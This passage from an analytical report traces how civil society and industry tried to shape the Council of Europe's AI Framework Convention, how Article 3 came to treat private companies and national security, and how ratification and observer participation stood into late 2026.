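The coalition then grew quickly. ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators*, apparently an early version of the March letter, lists about 50 organisations. By 5 March, AlgorithmWatch's copy (2024) had 92 organisations and some 30 individuals, including the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson and the Oxford law professor Sandra Wachter. AlgorithmWatch and ECNL collected the signatures. ECNL's later copy (2024) has about 100 organisations. One of the additions was EDRi, which had only republished the July 2023 statement.

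Where the July statement had eight demands, the March letter had two. The signatories asked the EU and the other negotiating parties to apply the treaty to companies on the same terms as public bodies, and to "unequivocally reject blanket exemptions" for national security and defence.

The shorter list suited a public campaign, and it attracted organisations well outside digital rights, including the European Broadcasting Union, journalists' and public service unions, and a federation of military associations. But it gave negotiators little guidance on a compromise. The signatories warned that states might leave companies "out of scope", which described the American aim better than it did the December options. They did not say which of the three options they could accept, or which duties on companies they would prioritise if they could not have them all.

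The campaigners' strongest argument was about where the harm occurs. During the final plenary, Hickok and Shattuck (2024) argued in *Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* that the challenges were clearest in the private sector, citing evidence from healthcare, hiring, credit and insurance. A treaty limited to public bodies would not cover many of the decisions that AI makes about people. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy regulator, also objected that such a limit contradicted the treaty's "transversal" purpose. Its staff had sat in the EU delegation, so the criticism came from inside the negotiations as well as from campaigners.

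### Why companies said so little

The technology industry's clearest public intervention was a letter to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken on 24 January 2024. In it, three trade associations, the Chamber of Progress, the Developers Alliance and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), opposed binding standards for private industry. SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* presents the letter as a reply to CAIDP's. The headline gets the associations' position backwards, since they wanted the exemption.

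The associations wrote in the letter, published by SIIA (2024), that Congress had held dozens of hearings on AI and that state legislatures were considering over 170 bills. They argued that a treaty would pre-empt this debate, and that its binding rules might conflict with the executive order and with promises AI companies had already made to the White House. They also warned of discrimination against American firms. Their example was the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on dominant online platforms, under which the Commission had named six companies, five of them American and none European.

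The first argument resembled the US government's own and deserved an answer, but the others were less convincing. The Digital Markets Act is EU legislation, and the Council of Europe could not impose a treaty on a country that had not joined it. The associations described the Council as an "unelected European body" to which Washington would be "relinquishing" authority, but the US was helping to write the text and could decline to ratify it.

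Business observers in Strasbourg saw little to oppose. Hoxtell found that American companies did not expect the treaty to lead to new rules for them, while companies in Europe would have to follow the AI Act anyway. The observers asked for consistency with existing rules, a narrow definition of AI in line with the OECD's, and duties that reflected each company's part in building or using a system. The December draft replaced the broad July definition with wording that closely follows the OECD's. The drafters later attributed this choice to the quality of the OECD's work and the need for common terms across countries, so it is hard to tell how much business influenced it.

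Matthias Spielkamp, AlgorithmWatch's executive director, thought corporate lobbying was very likely one reason governments had retreated from regulating Big Tech. That may be true of the AI Act, but there is little public evidence that it is true of this treaty. The US had demanded an exemption long before the three associations wrote to Blinken.

### National security, where the allies changed sides

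On national security, the observers were closer to the US than to the EU. American officials wanted the treaty to cover security uses of AI. They reasoned that any state could eventually apply to join, and that governments that abused human rights, such as China's, should not be able to join without accepting limits on surveillance and similar uses. They also thought that if the treaty was to set a global norm, democracies should not exempt themselves on security grounds.

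The Commission could not agree, because EU governments had given it no mandate to include national security in the treaty. They regard national security as their own responsibility and had insisted on excluding it from the AI Act. Each of the March letter's two demands thus had a powerful supporter that opposed the other demand. The US eventually accepted an exemption for national security, and the EU accepted that states need not apply the treaty's detailed rules to companies.

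Observers had proposed a compromise in September 2023. In a CINGO statement, they asked governments either to leave national security out of the text or to mention it only as a ground for restricting rights. Any such restriction would have to be clearly set out in law, necessary and proportionate. AlgorithmWatch's *The Council of Europe's Convention on AI* (2024) warned that governments could use the national security label for facial recognition in public places, border control and the scanning of social media profiles.

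The December draft contained four versions of the exemption. Two let a state exclude AI from the treaty when protecting "essential" security interests, if its activities complied with international law. Another let it restrict particular provisions on similar terms. The loosest let a state take whatever measures "it determines are necessary", consistent with its international obligations.

Under Article 3 of the final treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), a state "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities related to its national security interests, "with the understanding that" those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. Hoxtell counts that language as a victory for civil society, but it was a modest one. The final text dropped the word "essential" and replaced the "if" of the December versions, which had made compliance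 a condition of the exemption, with an "understanding".

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) narrows the exemption somewhat. The treaty still covers ordinary police work where national security is not at stake, and it covers the non-security uses of systems that also have security uses. Some of AlgorithmWatch's examples would therefore fall under the treaty, unless a government successfully described them as security measures.

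The observers had a harder case to make on defence, which the Council of Europe's founding statute places outside the organisation's remit. Article 3 uses the statute's words to exclude "matters relating to national defence" entirely. Research caused less dispute. Campaigners wanted duties from the earliest stage of development, but governments feared that these would stifle innovation. The treaty leaves out research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would not cover a developer's tests of the hiring tool on invented applications, but would probably cover tests on real candidates.

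### What Article 3 requires for companies

The final plenary opened on 11 March 2024, and governments settled the text that month. Article 3 requires each state to apply the treaty to public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf". According to the Explanatory Report, these actors include companies under contract with a public authority, so the rule covers a recruitment firm that screens candidates for a ministry.

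For all other private actors, a state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. This combines the structure of December's Option B with wording from Option C, but omits the word "progressively". Each state must also declare, when it signs or ratifies, how it will meet this duty. It can apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to Hoxtell, the Commission won the requirement to declare. A state can change its declaration at any time, and the drafters expected states that chose other measures to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolved.

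A state can no longer stay silent on cases like the supermarket's hiring tool, because the declaration is compulsory. If it chooses "other appropriate measures", it must address the risks but need not give the rejected applicant the treaty's specific protections. The Explanatory Report accepts administrative and even voluntary measures and does not necessarily require new legislation, so the state could perhaps rely on its existing discrimination law and a code of practice for employers. It may not use the choice to limit its existing international human rights obligations.

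Hoxtell calls this outcome an opt-in, because the treaty's detailed obligations reach ordinary companies only where a state chooses to apply them. It resembles an opt-out in that a state can avoid those obligations by declaring another method, but Article 3 does not apply them by default. PACE, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, used the term "differentiated approach", which fits best because the treaty requires every state to deal with private AI but lets each decide whether to use the treaty's own rules. For the rejected applicant in a state that chooses other measures, however, the result may differ little from the opt-in that Washington proposed in 2023.

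## Verdicts on the adopted treaty and the observers' role since, 2024 to 2026

The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI), an observer that represents public human rights watchdogs, delivered a statement of concern on 14 March 2024, at the end of the final plenary and before governments adopted the treaty. ENNHRI was pleased that the draft gave people some way to complain and mentioned human dignity and public consultation. It also acknowledged "commendable goodwill" in dealing with obstacles during the talks. But it thought that the lighter treatment of companies left "an important protection gap", and that the draft lacked clear criteria for bans and strong independent oversight.

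ENNHRI also objected to the national security exemption. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict some rights for national security, but they must justify each restriction. A government that relies on the AI treaty's exemption does not have to justify itself under that treaty.

### The Parliamentary Assembly's opinion

The Committee of Ministers sent the draft to the Parliamentary Assembly on 20 March and wanted an opinion in time to adopt the treaty in May. The Assembly's legal affairs committee appointed Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic parliamentarian, to write the report, which the Council of Europe dates 16 April. Ævarsdóttir had attended several CAI plenaries for the Assembly but, like the observers, could not enter the Drafting Group. According to the report, the group settled some of the last compromises, particularly on scope, so late that the plenary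 had "no time for meaningful analysis and debate".

Since 2020, the Assembly had wanted a treaty that covered companies, so Ævarsdóttir was not a neutral witness. But her account fits the rushed timetable of the December 2023 plenary.

In its draft opinion, the committee welcomed the treaty but called the separate approach to companies "a significant loophole" for two main reasons. It argued that people and businesses cannot easily predict what the treaty requires if each state decides how to deal with private AI. It also saw no basis for treating private actors differently in the treaty, because the case law of the European Court of Human Rights already obliges states to protect people from abuses by those actors.

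The committee proposed eleven amendments, but none of them touched the clause on companies. Instead, it called on all member states to close the loophole themselves, by declaring on ratification that they would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors in full. It hoped that reporting and peer pressure would later bring others round. The amendments dealt with matters such as these:

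- A state could limit the treaty for national security or defence only where this was necessary, and the blanket exclusion of defence would go.
- States would have to set up mechanisms for banning or limiting unacceptable uses of AI, instead of only assessing whether they needed a ban.
- Health and the environment would get an article of their own, and so would the protection of whistleblowers.
- National oversight bodies would have powers to investigate and to act on complaints.

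In CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, Karine Caunes congratulated the parliamentarians for listening to experts and civil society, and called on the ministers to take up the Assembly's recommendations before adopting the treaty. The ministers adopted it on 17 May without changing the exemptions for security and defence or the weak clause on bans, and without adding an article on health or the environment.

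### The official defence

In its announcement of the adoption, which CAIDP reproduces, the Council of Europe described the clause on companies as a choice between two ways of complying and called this approach "necessary because of the differences in legal systems around the world". In a 2024 passage that Hoxtell quotes, Thomas Schneider, who had chaired the negotiations, similarly argued that AI governance had to be "binding yet flexible", with shared values but room for governments to fit the obligations to their own law.

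Article 34 of the treaty partly supports this argument. It allows only one reservation, for federal states, so a government that could not accept a particular duty needed flexibility in the text itself. But the drafters chose that rule too, and an opt-out clause on companies would also have provided that flexibility.

When the treaty opened for signature in September, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, called it "a strong and balanced text" and credited an "open and inclusive approach" to drafting, Irish Tech News reported. "Open and inclusive" fairly describes the CAHAI and, to a degree, the plenaries, but it is hard to reconcile with a Drafting Group that excluded every non-state observer and the Assembly's own rapporteur.

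### What the campaign groups concluded

On 6 June 2024, ECNL, writing as CINGO's representative, published *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024), which compared celebrating the treaty to celebrating an "(empty) eggshell". It gave three reasons: states could exclude AI used for national security, the general principles did not include health and the environment, and the language on states' duties was too imprecise to enforce with confidence. ECNL complained that governments had "blatantly ignored" calls to avoid double standards for public and private AI and to write rights as rights. It thought the proposed amendments could have improved the treaty considerably, and noted that the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and a UN special rapporteur on environmental defenders had echoed them.

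ECNL mentioned private companies, the main subject of the campaign three months earlier, only in that list of ignored calls. Perhaps it concentrated on what the ministers could still have changed in May, since even the Assembly's committee had not tried to reopen the compromise on companies. The point about health and the environment was not among the eight demands of July 2023. ECNL was right that the treaty has no such principle, although the preamble encourages states to consider wider risks to both.

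EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024), published on 10 July, is a guest article by ECNL, an EDRi member. It repeats the three criticisms in milder language and leaves out the complaint about double standards. It shows that EDRi was willing to give the critique a wider audience, but EDRi did not write a separate assessment, so the article should not count as a second, independent verdict.

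Hoxtell relies on warnings that AlgorithmWatch and Access Now gave about drafts during the negotiations. AlgorithmWatch argued in early 2024 that leaving companies out "would send a dangerous signal" and could make the treaty largely symbolic. The final text partly avoids this, because states must at least address the risks of private AI. In 2023, Access Now and others had warned that a treaty without enforceable rights could become a mere declaration of principles. That prediction was closer to the outcome, although the treaty binds the states that join it.

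The critics agreed on most of the flaws but took different positions on ratification. The Assembly's committee wanted governments to ratify the treaty and apply it to companies in full. ECNL neither endorsed ratification nor asked governments to refuse it, but promised to monitor states as they signed and ratified, and to press for the "strongest possible implementation". CAIDP had asked the ministers to change the draft, and its page on the adopted treaty adds no judgement to the official announcement, so it is unclear from these sources whether it wanted states to ratify the text without those changes.

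### The eight demands and the final text

The table sets the observers' demands of July 2023 against the adopted treaty.

| Demand | Final treaty | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Binding treaty with a broad definition, for public and private AI, without security or defence exemptions | Binding, with a definition close to the OECD's; weaker duty for companies; both exemptions remain | Partly |
| 2. Rights written as rights | Chapter III contains "general common principles" | No |
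| 3. International human rights law ahead of national law | Existing international obligations continue, but the treaty refers to national law alongside them | Partly |
| 4. Compulsory impact assessments | Article 16 requires states to ensure that risks and impacts are assessed, in a "graduated and differentiated" way | Largely, for public bodies |
| 5. Public register of assessments | None required | No |
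| 6. Clear criteria for bans | Each state assesses whether it needs a ban | No |
| 7. Effective remedies and procedural rights, without restrictions | Accessible and effective remedies, but procedural safeguards only where AI significantly affects human rights | Partly |
| 8. Independent, funded oversight at both levels, with a role for civil society | Independent national oversight; at the Council of Europe, a conference of states | Partly |

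The observers did best on impact assessments, but without a public register they may struggle to find out what those assessments conclude. Article 16, which covers the assessments, is also among the rules that states need not apply to ordinary companies, such as a supermarket that uses an AI hiring tool.

The European Data Protection Supervisor shared the observers' objection about bans. Shortly before the final plenary, it complained that the latest drafts had neither clear criteria nor examples of prohibited uses. According to the treaty's Explanatory Report, each state decides which uses are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

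### How much the observers influenced

Hoxtell concludes that civil society and business had limited influence on the treaty and that their restricted participation weakened its democratic legitimacy. Hoxtell nonetheless credits civil society with the impact assessments in Article 16, language in the Explanatory Report on subjects such as environmental impact assessments, and the wording that ties the national security exemption to international law.

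This evidence is thin because the study relies on a few interviews and cites the same one, alongside the treaty documents, for all three gains. Government officials also told Hoxtell that campaigners' arguments had affected negotiating positions and some of the final language. Their testimony adds support, but officials who had kept the observers out of the drafting had some reason to emphasise how much they had listened.

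The drafting history suggests that the first claim overstates the observers' influence. Governments in the CAHAI were already converging on impact assessments in 2021, and the Commission wanted a risk-based treaty that matched the AI Act. The observers may well have helped keep the assessments in the treaty or strengthen them, but they did not have to introduce the idea. Their influence on the security clause is also hard to isolate, because the United States had wanted security uses covered and all the December drafts already referred to international law or obligations.

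The claim about the Explanatory Report is easier to accept, since governments concede less there. The report does not bind states as the treaty does, but Hoxtell points out that the European Court of Human Rights could consult it when assessing the scope of the treaty's provisions, so its wording may matter in a later case.

Even with a seat in the Drafting Group, observers may not have changed the outcome on private companies. The Assembly had a formal right to give an opinion, and the European Data Protection Supervisor had staff in the EU delegation. Both criticised a narrow scope, but neither could overcome the American refusal to accept binding duties for companies. Access might have mattered more for less contested provisions, such as the public register, where observers could have found a government to sponsor a well-timed proposal.

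### One ratification in two years

The treaty was not in force as of late November 2026. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Overheid.nl), listed 21 signatories and one ratification on 23 October. Albania, the latest signatory, had signed in June. The Council of Europe's news pages (2026) showed no further ratification by 28 November.

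The only ratification came from the European Union, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented earlier in the year by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member, so the treaty still needs four more ratifications, including at least three from member states.

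Those three will probably have to come from outside the EU, which signed on behalf of its 27 countries. Of the Council of Europe's other 19 members, 15 have signed, including the UK, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not.

The remaining signatories are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay, none of which has ratified. Governments had weakened the clause on companies largely to bring in the Americans and their allies. The United States signed in September 2024 under President Biden, and the Trump administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. If the United States never ratifies, the other parties will have accepted a weaker treaty in return for only an American signature, although the flexible wording may still help to attract other countries.

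### What states have declared about companies

Three signatories have declared how they will deal with private companies, and Overheid.nl reproduces the declarations in full:

- Norway declared at signature, in September 2024, that it would apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors.
- Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025. It did not specify any.
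- The EU declared on ratification that it would apply Chapters II to VI to companies by implementing the AI Act, and added that other EU laws might contribute.

Norway's declaration is what the Assembly's committee had asked for. The EU also chose full application, but it uses the AI Act to carry it out. This bears out EU officials' expectation that the treaty would add few requirements for European businesses. Ukraine's declaration shows how little information a state can give under the compromise. A rejected applicant in Kyiv could not tell from it whether the government planned a new law, a voluntary code or no change.

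The database lists no declaration from the United States, the UK, Canada, Japan or Israel, the countries that had fought hardest against covering companies. They can still make one when they ratify, so it is not yet clear whether most governments will choose the weaker route, as campaigners feared.

### The observers after the CAI

Observers kept their place in the CAI after the treaty was finished and attended its last plenary in November 2025. The Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) replaced the CAI on 1 January 2026. Under the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025), the CDNET looks after the treaty and promotes ratification until the Conference of the Parties exists. It also continues work on HUDERIA, the voluntary impact assessment method. The CDNET's mandate lasts until the end of 2027.

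The observers' formal rights have changed little. CINGO is again a participant by right, and other civil society organisations can apply for observer status under the same resolution that governed admission to the CAI. None of them has a vote, and observers pay their own expenses. The ministers again asked for "meaningful engagement" with civil society without defining it. The terms of reference also do not guarantee observers a place in any smaller group that drafts documents.

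Unlike the CAI's mandate, these terms do not name the civil society organisations that may attend, so the CAI's observers needed new approval. The CDNET admitted 24 of them through a written procedure, according to the Council of Europe's report of the first plenary in April 2026. The Council of Europe's *CDNET holds its first plenary meeting in Strasbourg* (2026) records that the meeting elected Mario Hernández Ramos, a Spanish law professor who had chaired the CAI's last plenary, as chair and Schneider as vice-chair.

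CDNET meetings should be somewhat easier to attend than the later treaty talks were, because the committee holds two three-day plenaries a year and offers online participation. Online participation would help smaller organisations most if it lets them speak, which the CAI's video stream did not.

The terms of reference, unlike the CAI's, do not list technology companies as a separate category of observers. Companies can still work with the organisation in other ways. In October 2026, the Council of Europe and Microsoft, which had been an observer in the CAI, signed an agreement to cooperate on human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026).

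HUDERIA is the observers' most immediate opportunity for influence. The Council of Europe reports that the CDNET adopted two further parts of the method at its second plenary, in October 2026. One covers how to involve the people an AI system affects, and the other covers who is responsible for what during an AI project. Article 16 gives governments considerable freedom over how to assess risks, so this guidance could influence what they do. But no state has to use it, and an organisation that gets the wording it wants into HUDERIA must still persuade its own government to follow it.

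The Conference of the Parties will matter more once the treaty is in force, because it will be able to propose amendments and recommend how states should interpret the treaty. Each state must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, including on what the state has done about private companies. Those reports would give ECNL and others something specific to check, which they have lacked while the treaty awaits ratifications.

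The members of the Conference will be the EU and the states that have joined the treaty. The treaty asks them to cooperate with "relevant stakeholders", with public hearings where appropriate, but it does not give civil society a seat. Even the Parliamentary Assembly had to ask to take part. The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure within 12 months of the treaty's entry into force, and the observers will have to persuade the governments writing those rules to admit them.
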